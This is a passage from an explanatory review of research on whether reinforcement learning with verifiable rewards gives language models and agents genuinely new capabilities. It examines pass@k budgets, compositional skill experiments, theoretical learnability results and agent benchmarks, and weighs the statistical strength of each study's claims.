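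A stronger base model also gets more signal from hard problems. Raising the success rate on a problem from 0.1% to 1% raises the share of useful groups of eight attempts from 0.8% to 7.7%. Problems that gave almost no signal at first may give more as training progresses, so a long run over a wide range of problems could go well beyond what the base model solved in 1,000 attempts. A larger model can solve harder problems, but those it never solves still give GRPO nothing to reward directly.

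The term "base model" can also be misleading. DeepCoder, one of the programming models in Yue and colleagues' comparison, started from a model that had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. If RLVR produces a new method in one model and a developer distils it into the next, comparing the second model before and after RLVR will show only sharpening. Models trained partly on the previous generation's outputs could therefore gain new abilities over several generations, even if tests within each generation never showed RLVR adding any.

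Outsiders can't run the comparison on leading commercial models, because companies seldom release the base versions. They therefore can't tell whether the new FrontierMath solutions came from better pretraining, RLVR, tools, or a combination. Developers could narrow down the explanations by giving the base model several thousand attempts at each problem that its reasoning version was the first to solve, and publishing how many succeeded.

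## Testing whether training combines old skills into new ones

Comparing a base model with its trained version is limited, even with full access to both, because nobody knows exactly what the base model learned in pretraining. If the base model solves a competition problem once in 500 attempts, it may have seen a similar solution before or built one from simpler skills. Some researchers have therefore invented artificial tasks. They know which elementary skills the model has, because they taught or measured them, and they can test it on combinations it has never seen. However, these tasks are far simpler than real mathematics or programming.

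RLVR might make a long solution possible by making each step more reliable, or by teaching the model to combine steps it could already perform separately. The experiments give some support to both explanations.

### More reliable steps

Suppose a problem takes ten independent steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem in about 0.1% of attempts (0.5^10). If training raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it succeeds in about 35% of attempts (0.9^10). An evaluator who gave the untrained model 128 attempts would have an 88% chance of seeing no successes.

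This suggests a way around GRPO's inability to learn from groups of attempts that all fail. At first, the model hardly ever solves the ten-step problem, but it often succeeds at the single steps. By practising those steps, it could learn to solve the long problem without ever training on it.

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that RLVR creates new capabilities in this way. They tested the idea on four invented systems of symbols, each with an operation that combines two items into one. In a system modelled on the Enigma cipher machine, an item is three letters, and the model combines two items by adding the letters' positions in the alphabet, counting A as 0 and starting again after Z. Combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B. The other systems used coded moves along a line, knitting instructions and turns of a Rubik's cube. The researchers used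 GRPO to train six Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, on single operations only, 3,200 from each system. They then tested the models on 800 problems that chained two to five operations.

They counted a problem as out of reach if the untrained model failed all 128 attempts, and as newly solvable if the trained model succeeded at least one time in eight. Of the problems out of reach, 22.6% became solvable, with an average success rate of about 60%. Luck can't explain this, because even a problem with a true success rate of 2.3%, about the highest compatible with 128 failures, would pass the one-in-eight threshold by chance less than once in a million tests. Guessing is also unlikely to help, since the cipher system alone has 17,576 possible answers.

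The budget of 128 attempts is more questionable. Wang and colleagues give the example of a five-step problem on which the model gets each step right 30% of the time. It then solves the whole problem in 0.24% of attempts, and in 17% once training has raised the success rate on each step to 70%. With the 1,024 attempts that Yue and colleagues allowed, the untrained model would have a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once, so by their standard the same training would count as sharpening. This objection does not apply to much longer problems. On a 30-step problem, an untrained model that gets each step right 50% of the time would need about a billion attempts per success, while a trained model that gets each step right 90% of the time would succeed in 4% of attempts.

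Some of the gain may also come from eliciting skills the models already had, since the average reward began near zero even on single operations and the checker accepted only exact matches inside a box. Giving the untrained models a few worked examples would show how much.

### Whether steps are independent

Besides independence, the calculation assumes that joining the steps adds no difficulty. To check the calculation, Wang and colleagues tested each step separately, supplying the correct result of the previous ones. They multiplied the success rates and compared the product with the success rate on the whole problem. The correlations between the two ranged from 0.69 to 0.96.

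These correlations show that models do better on problems whose steps are easier for them, but not that the product formula predicts the right success rates. If a model solved every problem exactly half as often as the formula predicted, the correlation would still be perfect. The study also found that success rates fell roughly geometrically as chains grew, as they would if the steps succeeded or failed independently. But they would also fall geometrically if carrying each result into the next step added a fixed chance of failure.

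Using an average in the formula can also give too low an estimate of the success rate. Suppose a model gets 99% of steps right on four fifths of the problems and 54% on the rest. Its average is 90% per step, but it would solve about 72% of ten-step problems instead of the 35% given by the formula, because its mistakes are mostly on problems it would have failed anyway.

### Learning to join steps

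In one experiment, practice on single steps wasn't enough to teach a model to combine them. For *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 small functions that change a string of characters and gave them meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring characters and func_15 puts each character in angle quotation marks, so func_15(func_16("aab")) gives «a»«b». The model had to predict the result without running any code.

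They first taught all 25 functions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters. The model saw each function's definition and wrote out its reasoning, and the researchers kept the correct answers. They then trained the model on those answers with the definitions removed, so that it had to learn what each name meant. This method, called rejection fine-tuning, is a form of supervised training, which teaches a model to reproduce given text. For the next stage, they divided the functions into two sets. The model practised with one set, and the tests used chains of up to six functions from the other.

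After reinforcement learning on single functions, the model scored about 90% on them. If steps were independent, it should have scored 81% on chains of two and 73% on chains of three. It scored less than 25% on two and close to zero on three or more. Some of the shortfall may have occurred because one function's output can be an odd input string for the next. But a gap of this size suggests that the model hadn't learned to apply one function to the result of another.

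Reinforcement learning on chains of two functions raised accuracy on chains of three from about 5% to 30%, and on chains of four from 1% to 15%. The model had not practised on the longer chains or on any combination of these functions. On chains of five or six, it reached only a few percent. After training, the model less often ignored one of the functions or misunderstood how they fitted together, and 55% of its remaining failures were wrong predictions of what a single function would do.

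Wang and colleagues' models may have managed without practice on chains because each problem repeated a single operation, much as adding five numbers repeats addition. A language model has seen many sums and probably knows how to carry a result forward. Applying several different functions from the inside out, given only their names, is less familiar. *OMEGA* (2025) tested combinations of different mathematical skills and got results closer to Yuan and colleagues'. Reinforcement learning on separate skills often raised accuracy on each above 69%, but in almost all cases the models still failed when a solution needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that practising separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks, but that practising combined tasks also improves the separate skills.

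Yuan and colleagues also gave the model more rejection fine-tuning, using correct solutions to the chains of two. Accuracy on chains of three improved by less than 1%, so seeing correct combinations did not teach the general skill. However, this comparison can't isolate what reinforcement learning added, because it differs from rejection fine-tuning in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps producing new attempts as it improves, and the training also makes wrong answers less likely.

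*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a similar contrast in an experiment that also controlled the pretraining. The researchers pretrained a model on chains of simple symbol replacements, then rewarded only correct final answers. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more attempts, while with rejection fine-tuning, performance improved early and then levelled off. The comparison with many more attempts helps answer the objection about small budgets, and the known pretraining data rules out that the model had seen the solutions before.

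Some of Yuan and colleagues' chains may in effect be shorter than intended, because some functions can leave their input unchanged. Removing repeated neighbours, for instance, does nothing to "abc". *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reuses the task with 21 of the 25 functions, dropping those that duplicate another or leave most of the paper's inputs unchanged. If all four dropped functions did nothing, about 41% of random three-function chains would contain at least one of them and would really be chains of two or fewer. The true share is probably lower, since some of the dropped functions were duplicates, but part of the reported success on three functions may be success on two.

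Their problems also state which functions to apply and in what order, whereas in mathematics choosing what to combine is often the hard part. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player must work out how to combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Models trained on puzzles with three or four numbers also improved on puzzles with five, where a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved nearly 70% within 32 attempts each. The study suggests that the main obstacle is choosing early steps with later ones in mind.

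*Select and Improve* (2026) found a case in which reinforcement learning did not teach a model to combine skills. Its problems chain calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. Reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts brought large gains when the earlier supervised training had included two-part examples, but no gain when it hadn't, even though the model could do each part. The study describes this as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The starting point may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues' model practised on chains of two, some of which it could already solve, while a model that starts on three parts without having learned to join them may never produce a correct answer to learn from.

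### When right-or-wrong rewards are enough

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, study this dependence on the starting point mathematically. Their simplified model has a fixed set of skills and chooses one at each step, and a checker sees only the final result. For each skill and step they define the task-advantage ratio,

ρ = P(success if the model chooses this skill here) / P(success if it chooses another).

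The average update contains the factor 1 − 1/ρ, so training makes a choice more common when ρ is above 1 and less common when ρ is below 1.

They prove that training will very probably find the right combination if, at every step, the right choice has a ratio of at least 1 + α and every wrong choice has a ratio below 1. Their bound on the number of updates grows roughly with the square of the chain's length. It also grows as α shrinks and as the untrained model becomes less likely to make the right choices. Halving an already small initial probability roughly quadruples the bound.

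The size of α depends on how much a mistake matters. In one of the paper's examples, each wrong choice multiplies the chance of success by λ, so α is at least (1 − λ)/λ. When a wrong choice halves the chance of success (λ = 0.5), α is at least 1. When it lowers that chance by only a tenth (λ = 0.9), the guaranteed minimum drops to 0.11, because the final result then gives less information about whether the choice was wrong.

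Parity problems are much harder. The answer depends on whether a hidden selection of the input bits contains an odd or even number of a certain symbol, and the model has to learn which bits count. Any wrong selection still gives the correct answer half the time, so a right decision about one bit helps only if all the others are right too. For a model that starts by choosing at random, α is 1/2^(d−1) with d bits, which is 1 in 512 for ten bits and about 1 in 537 million for 30. The model has every skill it needs, but learning the right combination from final answers could take exponentially long.

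In another example, training settles on the wrong solution. The prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two more digits, each 1 or 2. Writing 1, 1 is always correct, writing 2, 2 is correct only when the prompt is 1, and a mixture is always wrong. Let p be the model's initial probability of writing 1 at each step. Choosing 1 then succeeds with probability p, because the other digit must also be 1. Choosing 2 succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2, because the other digit must be 2 and the prompt must be 1. Choosing 1 is therefore more likely to succeed only if p is greater than one third, in which case training converges on perfect accuracy. If p is less than one third, training converges on always writing 2, 2, and accuracy stays at 50%.

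With p at 30%, the untrained model already writes the perfect solution in 9% of its attempts, yet training still eliminates it. So training may not reinforce the right solution even if the base model sometimes produces it, because a more common shortcut can earn more reward. The threshold depends on the algorithm. For GRPO with very large groups, the same calculation gives a threshold of one quarter, because GRPO gives more weight to rare successes.

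Something similar happens in real models. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a single geometry problem, which the model sometimes answered correctly without showing any working. Over 58 updates, the model's average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 65.0% to 48.4%.

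Barzilai and colleagues assume that RLVR leaves elementary skills fixed and changes only the choice among them, so their theory can't settle whether RLVR creates new ones. They base that assumption partly on Yue and colleagues' results, so citing the theory as further support for those results would be circular.

### Features that appear during training

The study that trained on the geometry problem also looked for new skills inside the model. It used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can often tell what a feature represents from the words that activate it. The study fitted the autoencoder to one layer of the fully trained model, then applied it unchanged to 29 versions saved between the second update and the last.

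The researchers scored each feature by how much more it responded to words typical of reasoning than to other words. Of the 24,576 features, 13 scored close to zero in the early versions and clearly above zero by the end. The researchers could interpret four of these. One responds to the phrase that introduces a final answer, another to the opening of a structured plan such as "Identify the condition", a third to "we can write" before a new equation, and the fourth to verbs such as "test" and "using". They concluded that RLVR had built new reasoning behaviours instead of amplifying old ones.

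The evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The researchers fitted the probe to the final model, so it may miss the same behaviour in the base model if the base model represents it differently. A score near zero doesn't mean a feature was inactive, since a feature that responded equally to reasoning words and other words would also score near zero. The early readings also come from a model that had already begun training. The base model had trained on a great deal of mathematical text, so it could surely write "we can write" or announce a final answer.

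The results do show that the model's internal activity changed in a consistent direction during training, and that the changes partly match recognizable habits of problem-solving. A stronger test would fit one probe to the base and trained models together, then switch off the 13 features. If the trained model then failed mainly on problems the base model couldn't solve, the features would probably be part of what training added.

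### Whether a new combination is a new capability

Yuan and colleagues define a new skill as a reasoning strategy that combines abilities a model already has to solve problems it previously could not. Wang and colleagues also call the result a new capability, although they accept that RLVR may add no new knowledge. People who take the stricter view reply that the base model already had all the parts and could have combined them, so training only made it use what it had.

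The dispute is partly about words, but the two views also lead to different predictions. If RLVR only brings out solutions that the base model already produces occasionally, the base model should be able to match nearly everything the trained model can do, given a large but feasible number of attempts. If RLVR builds new combinations of skills, the number of attempts the base model needs should soon become impractical as problems get longer. Yue and colleagues' results on standard benchmarks mostly fit the first prediction, and the symbol-replacement experiment fits the second. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks explain the difference, because training is unlikely to teach a model new ways of combining skills when it can already solve most of the problems.

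The views also differ on what further training could achieve. If a learned combination becomes a building block, the next round of training can combine it with others, and the range of solvable problems can keep growing. If training only draws on a fixed stock of rare solutions, progress should slow as those solutions run out. The gains on chains of three and four after practice on chains of two favour the building-block view, but they shrank quickly as the chains got longer, so they don't show that the process can continue for many rounds.

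The stricter standard, which excludes recombination, would also exclude much of what we ordinarily call learning a skill. A child who learns long division already knows how to multiply and subtract, and a mathematician who proves a theorem uses centuries-old rules of inference. Yuan and colleagues base their definition on the psychologist John Anderson's 1982 account, in which people acquire cognitive skills by combining existing ones and then internalizing the combination.

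The stricter view is still partly right, because we don't count every combination of skills as a new skill. Someone who can chop, fry and boil doesn't gain a capability with each new recipe, since they could have followed it the day before. A child who learns long division does gain one, because most children who can multiply and subtract would not work out the method by themselves. A reasonable test is therefore how hard the combination was to find before training, which for a model means how many attempts it would have needed.

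Some human learning does meet the stricter standard. For example, a person can't work out the meaning of a word in an unrelated foreign language by recombining words they already know. A model can acquire that kind of information from pretraining text or a teacher's solutions, but a reward based only on whether answers are right or wrong provides very little of it.

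## Testing agents that act over many steps

An agent can collect information while it works, so reinforcement learning might teach it to reach answers it could never have reached from memory. To check this, testers must limit both the number of attempts and the number of actions in each attempt.

### Attempts and rounds

Suppose an agent has to find the nationality of a film's director and knows nothing about the film. Its first search finds the director's name, and its second looks that person up. An agent limited to one search per attempt can find the name but can't then look the person up. Extra attempts help little because each starts without the results of the others, so the agent would have to guess the name to search for the director directly. If it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing correctly on each attempt, it has about a 6% chance of doing so at least once in 64 attempts. With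 a second search in the same attempt, it could use the name it had already found.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) extends pass@k to account for how much an agent can interact. PASS@(k,T) is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds when each attempt may include at most T rounds of interaction, such as a search and its result. Testers estimate it with the usual pass@k formula, separately for each T. With T = 0, the agent has no tools and the measure is ordinary pass@k. Raising k still separates tasks the agent solves reliably from those it solves occasionally, while raising T shows which tasks it can solve only with more interaction.

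The paper includes a proof that the score can't fall as T rises, because an agent can leave spare rounds unused. The proof assumes that the agent behaves the same way whatever the limit, which wasn't true in the experiment. On questions that compare two things, the untrained model succeeded in 31.6% of single attempts when it could search twice, but 18.6% when it could search five times. Each figure comes from 6,400 attempts, so the drop is not just noise. Perhaps the agent kept searching when it already had enough to answer.

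### Imitation and reinforcement learning on the same problems

Zhai and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters. They took 200 training problems from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require facts from two Wikipedia articles. Half were comparison questions, for which the agent can run two searches in either order. The other half were chained questions like the one about the film director. Each search returned the best match from ten paragraphs, two of which were relevant.

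The researchers trained one copy of the model by imitation, meaning supervised training on worked solutions. They built one solution for each of 200 problems from the dataset's notes on which paragraphs contain the evidence. Another copy trained on the same problems with GRPO and was rewarded only for correct answers. Each version then made 64 attempts at each of 300 new problems. On 200 of these, it could run up to five searches per attempt. The other 100 were mathematics problems without tools, included as a control because neither copy had trained on mathematics.

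| Problems solved at least once | Base model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning | Imitation: gained / lost | Reinforcement learning: gained / lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tools | 84 | 89 | 84 | 5 / 0 | 3 / 3 |
| Comparison questions | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 / 2 | 5 / 1 |
| Chained questions | 77 | 73 | 81 | 3 / 7 | 5 / 1 |
| All 300 | 243 | 247 | 251 | 13 / 9 | 13 / 5 |

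Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what an agent can do on chained questions, while imitation shrinks it. They call the expansion substantial on chained questions and small on comparison questions, although the counts are the same for both.

Their other main evidence is how the gap on chained questions changes with the number of attempts:

| Attempts | Base model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
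|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.3% | 27.4% | 33.5% |
| 4 | 53.5% | 48.9% | 54.1% |
| 16 | 67.5% | 64.1% | 69.0% |
| 64 | 77% | 73% | 81% |

Reinforcement learning made the model slightly worse when it had one attempt at a task and better when it had many. Yue and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics and programming, where the trained models did better with few attempts but the base models did better with many. If the new pattern is real, the training did something other than sharpening.

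### How strong the evidence is

On the chained questions, the base model and the one trained by reinforcement learning had different results on only six of the 100 problems, which split five to one. If training had made no difference, each of the six would be as likely to be a loss as a gain, and a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur 22% of the time. By this calculation, an exact sign test, the result is compatible with chance. So is the seven-to-three loss from imitation, since a split at least that uneven would occur 34% of the time.

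The direct comparison between the two trained models gives stronger evidence. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine chained questions that the model trained by imitation did not, and the imitation model solved one that the reinforcement learning model did not. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. But there are nine such comparisons (three pairs of models on three types of problem), so one result at 2% is only moderately surprising. In the mathematics control, the imitation model gained five problems and lost none, which would occur by chance 6% of the time. Training on 200 questions about Wikipedia articles is unlikely to teach competition mathematics, so this result shows how easily a gap of five problems can arise without any new ability.

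When the two types of search question are pooled, reinforcement learning has ten gains and two losses. If it made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. This is some evidence that reinforcement learning helped the agent answer questions by searching, but not that it helped more when the agent had to chain searches.

Zhai and colleagues defend their result with simulations that repeat each model's attempts at the success rates they measured. For chained questions, the 95% intervals are two to eight problems gained and one to five lost. To support the result, the gains have to exceed the losses by more than chance would produce, and the two intervals overlap considerably. Zhai and colleagues stress that the gains are well above zero, but a count of gained problems can't be negative, and two runs of the same model would also each solve a few problems that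 the other missed.

The lead of four chained questions also appeared in only one of the three versions trained by reinforcement learning. That version, 150 training steps earlier, solved 78, one more than the base model. A variant with an extra reward for retrieving new combinations of paragraphs also solved 78, although a hardware conflict had cut its training short.

Zhai and colleagues attribute the difference between the models trained by imitation and by reinforcement learning to how they learned, because both used the same problems. But the imitation copy studied 200 solutions written to a template for about 12 minutes, while the reinforcement learning copy made 16,000 attempts of its own over 55 hours, so they also differed in the amount and variety of text they learned from. A closer comparison would have a model imitate the successful attempts from the reinforcement learning run.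 Imitation also scored higher on single attempts at comparison questions, with 39.8% against 27.8% for reinforcement learning.

### Whether the added problems were out of reach

Zhai and colleagues define an agent's boundary as all the problems it would solve with unlimited attempts at a given T. They say the base model could not solve the added chained questions in any number of attempts. But they tested only 64 attempts per problem, so the base model's success rate on any one of these questions could still be as high as about 4.6%.

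The base model was still improving when the test stopped at 64 attempts. It solved 67.5% of the chained questions with 16 attempts and 77% with 64, a gain of nearly five percentage points for each doubling. If that rate continued, it would solve about 81% or 82% with 128 attempts, as many as the trained model solved with 64. The trained model would also solve more with extra attempts, but the base model would need only about twice as many attempts to match it.

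More varied behaviour could explain a lead of that size. In 64 attempts at a chained question, the base model tried an average of 40.1 different search sequences, compared with 45.5 for the model trained by reinforcement learning and 14.7 for the imitating model. A higher temperature, which helped Codex when it had 100 attempts, might give the base model the same variety without further training. Zhai and colleagues used only one temperature, 0.7, and list testing others among the most important next steps.

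The scores at lower search limits also raise a doubt about chaining. When limited to one search, the base model solved 67 of the 100 chained questions and the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 71. A second search added nine to each. The four-question lead therefore existed even when neither model could chain searches. With only ten paragraphs to choose from, one search may often find the paragraph containing the answer, and the models may have remembered or guessed some facts.

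The researchers also read the attempts at the five chained questions that the model answered only after training. The base model's first search usually found the right paragraph, but it then repeated the original question, wrote too specific a query or picked out the wrong name. The trained model copied the right name into its second search. This is what we would expect if training had taught the model to chain searches, but the researchers chose these five questions because the trained model had solved them.

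Zhai and colleagues' explanation of the gain is also hard to reconcile with calling it a new capability. They think reinforcement learning added few new strategies and mainly made the model more likely to use the existing ones that more often lead to correct answers. If so, the base model would also solve the added problems given enough attempts, and by their own definition it already had the capability. A practical standard, based on how many attempts the base model needs, could count the capability as new even if the strategies were not, but it would require a much larger gap than one doubling of attempts.

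### Tasks the base model almost never completes

A gap that large is more likely on tasks where the base model hardly ever succeeds, but reinforcement learning has few successes to reward on those tasks. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found this problem in SciWorld, a simulated laboratory where an agent carries out experiments by typing commands. (This is a different Liu from the lead author of *ProRL*.) Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's success rate stayed near zero even after extensive reinforcement learning. Imitating expert demonstrations raised it to 18.0%, which gave reinforcement learning enough successes to reward, and further training with reinforcement learning added another 20.2 percentage points.

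Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, used the same order of training on TravelPlanner, where an agent looks up flights, hotels and other details and writes an itinerary that meets every constraint. The models first imitated 1,198 successful attempts by a DeepSeek model, with an average of 9.2 tool calls each, and then practised on about 1,000 other requests. The researchers compared four ways of rewarding the plans, and these are the best results on 1,000 test requests:

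| Parameters | Base model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.0% | 6.9% | 34.9% |
| 3 billion | 0.0% | 12.2% | 49.9% |
| 7 billion | 0.1% | 19.7% | 62.8% |

For someone who wants a usable itinerary, the change from 0.1% to 62.8% is a new ability. It is less clear which stage created it, because the scores don't measure how the imitating model would do with more attempts. If it had a 19.7% chance of completing each request, it would complete 67% of them at least once in five attempts, and reinforcement learning might have added only reliability. If it instead completed a fifth of the requests every time and never completed the rest, most of the later gain would be new ability. Running the imitating model a few hundred times on each request would distinguish the two cases.

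The 7-billion-parameter model also outperformed much larger commercial models. Even Kimi-K2.5, one of the leading models, completed fewer than 15% of requests. The comparison favours the small model because it had trained for this test, so the result mainly shows how much practice in an environment improves performance there.

*Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models*, a survey by Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), states that the capability boundaries of base models remain "largely unbreached". It attributes this to rare rewards, the huge number of possible actions, and training in which a model learns only from its own attempts. The statement does not directly contradict Zhai and colleagues, because it concerns RLVR for complex reasoning and the survey reports no experiments on agents. The survey recommends a method called RL-PLUS, which adds outside data to the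 model's own attempts. The SciWorld experiment supports the survey's point about models learning only from their own attempts, since reinforcement learning made no progress there until the model had seen someone else's solutions.

### Environments the agent did not train in

If training teaches an agent a general skill of acting over many steps, the agent should also improve in environments it wasn't trained in. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five environments at a time and tested them in all five. The environments were an online shop, a question-answering task with a search engine, a simulated household, a crafting game and a grid world. Scores in the training environment rose by an average of 51 points for the smaller model and 41 for the larger. Scores in the other four rose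 by an average of 3.3 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger.

The results behind these averages vary widely. Practice with the search engine raised the larger model's score in the shop from 28.6 to 47.1, apparently because the model learned to search for key details instead of pasting in the whole instruction. But practice in BabyAI, the grid world, lowered the shop score to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on the list.

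Liu and colleagues trained the Llama model in one of four environments, from two starting points, and tested it in environments outside the training. Success rates fell in 16 of 18 comparisons. After training in the shop, for example, the success rate in the simulated household dropped from 25.8% to 10.8%. When the researchers added irrelevant text to what the agent saw in half of its practice attempts, the rate dropped only to 17.8%, so part of the loss probably came from the agent getting used to the exact form of the shop's pages. The two studies used different models and starting points, which may explain why one found small gains and the other found mostly losses.

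Imitation training on TravelPlanner transferred to other tasks better than the reinforcement learning that followed it. Wu and colleagues tested their models on seven sets of factual questions, with a Wikipedia search engine as the only tool. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 18.1% before training and 41.9% after imitation. After reinforcement learning, it averaged between 36.7% and 42.9%, depending on the reward. The reward that worked best for travel plans produced the 36.7% score.

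All these tests measured average success on single attempts, so they can't show whether an agent lost an ability or merely became less reliable at it. They do show that much of what agents learn is specific to the environment they practised in. But practice carried over well to harder tasks within the same environment. The larger Qwen model's score on hard shopping tasks rose from 17.4 to 77.5 after it practised only on easy ones.

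An agent can also learn skills one environment at a time. When Xi and colleagues trained the larger model in the shop and then in the crafting game, it scored slightly higher in the game than a model trained only on the game, and its shop score hardly changed. A developer could build a broadly useful agent by adding environments in this way, as we would expect from Newport's version of the claim. Meta, Meituan and Tencent, which all develop large models, took part in some of this research, but none of the trained models had more than 8 billion parameters. Larger models might learn something more general from training on thousands of environments.

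### Dividing the credit between model, tools and harness

When developers update an agent, they often train the model further, give it new tools, and rewrite the harness, which supplies the prompts and limits the number of steps, all at once. The new score reflects the combination of these parts. To find out what each part contributed, testers can change one and keep the others fixed.

The harness can matter a great deal even when the model and the tool stay the same. Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement*, report results for two models with a Wikipedia search engine. They ran each model untrained in two ways. One was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model writes a thought, takes an action and reads the result, and the other was Search-o1, which builds searching into the model's reasoning. They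 also tested Search-R1, which trains the model to search by reinforcement learning. The averages for questions that need several searches were:

| Set-up | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no further training | 2.1% | 30.0% |
| Search-o1, no further training | 16.1% | 34.8% |
| Search-R1, after reinforcement learning | 43.2% | 45.4% |

Reinforcement learning appears to add 41 points to Qwen2.5-7B's score compared with the untrained model using ReAct, but only 27 compared with the untrained model using Search-o1. An even better harness for the untrained model might reduce the difference further. Qwen3-4B leads Qwen2.5-7B by 28 points in the ReAct loop but by only two after training, so most of its initial lead was probably skill at working in that loop.

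In Zhai and colleagues' experiment, changing one harness setting, the limit on searches, could replace one of the apparent benefits of training. With up to five searches, the model trained by reinforcement learning clearly beat the base model on single attempts at comparison questions. But the base model limited to two searches did better than the trained model at any limit.

The researchers also swapped models partway through a task. They took the searches and results from a successful attempt by one model and asked either the same model or the other to write the final answer. With the base model's searches, the base model answered 10 of 77 chained questions correctly and the trained model 11. With the trained model's searches, each answered 12 of 81 correctly. These differences are too small to tell whether training improved the searching or the reasoning. All four success rates were between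 13% and 15%, even though every set of results had previously led to a correct answer. The researchers had replaced the usual step-by-step prompt with one that asked for a short answer straight away, and this seems to have mattered far more than the choice of model.

Taking away the tools shows what they contribute, but the answer can depend on which part one changes first. These are the results for comparison questions, with 64 attempts:

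| | No searches | Up to five searches |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6% | 82% |
| After imitation | 67% | 85% |

Search and imitation together raised the score by 79 points. If we add search first, it accounts for 76 of those points and imitation for 3. If we add imitation first, it accounts for 61 and search for 18. Neither order is more correct. One solution is to average over the two orders, which gives search 47 points and imitation 32. (Economists call this average the Shapley value.) With only one attempt per question, the same calculation gives imitation 23 points and search 15.

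A comparison question often has only two plausible answers, so an agent that guessed should get most of them right within 64 attempts. The base model scored 6% when it couldn't search, which suggests that it seldom gave a usable answer. Much of imitation's share may come from teaching the model to answer even when it can't search, which is elicitation.

An average over many questions also hides cases where a tool does harm. Chen and Zong's team had a model try each training question both with and without search. Search deserves credit for a correct answer when the model can't answer correctly without it. Sometimes the model answered correctly only without search, because misleading results led it to a wrong answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model search more often on questions it already answered correctly, and some of those answers became wrong. Adding the paired attempts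 as a training signal raised accuracy by an average of 1.85 points and reduced searches by 18%.

Testing two versions each of the model, the tools and the harness in every combination takes eight runs. Published comparisons between old and new agents often include only two, the all-old combination and the all-new one. The most useful addition is a run of the old model with the new tools and harness, because any problems it solves didn't require a new model. The reverse test, with the new model in the old harness, is harder to interpret. A model trained in one harness may do badly in another because it has learned to rely on features of the first, as the BabyAI agent did with its list of actions.

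## Checking whether gains reach tasks unlike the training

The agents that Xi and colleagues trained improved greatly in the environment they practised in, but only slightly in the others. Newport's version of the claim implies that all AI training works this way. If it does, developers can keep adding skills one at a time, but very little will carry over to tasks they did not prepare for. This is the most careful form of the sceptical case, because people who hold it can accept that models do new things and that scores will keep rising.

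### A growing stock of templates

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI progress, argued for this view in detail in 2025. In his account, a language model solves a problem by retrieving a template for the most similar type of problem from a huge store and filling in the details. A person can instead study an unfamiliar problem, build a new picture of it from its details, and correct that picture until it fits. Training adds templates to the model's store, so the nearest one gets closer to the problem at hand. Reinforcement learning adds templates for reasoning and for acting over many steps, but on this view the model still solves problems by retrieving templates and filling them in.

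Ruthenis expects models to keep improving in the same areas and at the same pace as long as computing power, data and algorithms do too. He also concedes that a large enough store of templates would match human reliability. But he thinks covering complicated problems this way is so inefficient that developers will run out of resources first, probably around 2030.

One critic objected that something must then visibly stop improving. If models never manage projects that take a person more than a month, for example, METR's time horizon has to level off below a month, which would be the kind of wall Ruthenis says he doesn't expect. Ruthenis answered that scientific innovation lags far behind other skills, though he would expect scores to rise even on a simple benchmark of innovation. He said models fail to improve at certain ways of thinking, rather than at any type of task, and that these ways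 of thinking would let a model do some tasks with far less computation.

That answer makes his claim hard to test with benchmarks, since both sides now predict rising scores on all of them. The claim is really about cost. Ruthenis did say he would change his mind if a model could solve ever harder research problems the longer it worked, with little extra human supervision, and if the gains came much faster from one long line of thought than from many parallel attempts. The second condition excludes systems that generate thousands of answers and pick the most common one.

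Another critic pointed out that a skill can improve for years before anyone notices. Suppose a model starts four standard deviations below the average person at innovation, and each new generation improves by one. Users would see no innovations from the first few generations, even though the skill was improving as fast as any other. The lack of AI innovations in early 2025 was therefore only weak evidence for Ruthenis's view. Models have since solved some open problems in mathematics.

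### Putting more tasks into training

The computer scientist Andrew Ng describes similar limits for developers in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*. Training on the public web gave models broad knowledge, but developers have used nearly all of it. To improve a model's knowledge of one programming language or one niche in finance, they may have to find or generate a lot of specialized data and clean it. To teach a model to use a web browser, they may build many simulated environments where it practises a narrow set of tasks. People learn a wider range of tasks from much less text and practice. Ng still expects rapid progress, because the piecemeal work continues and models generalize to some degree.

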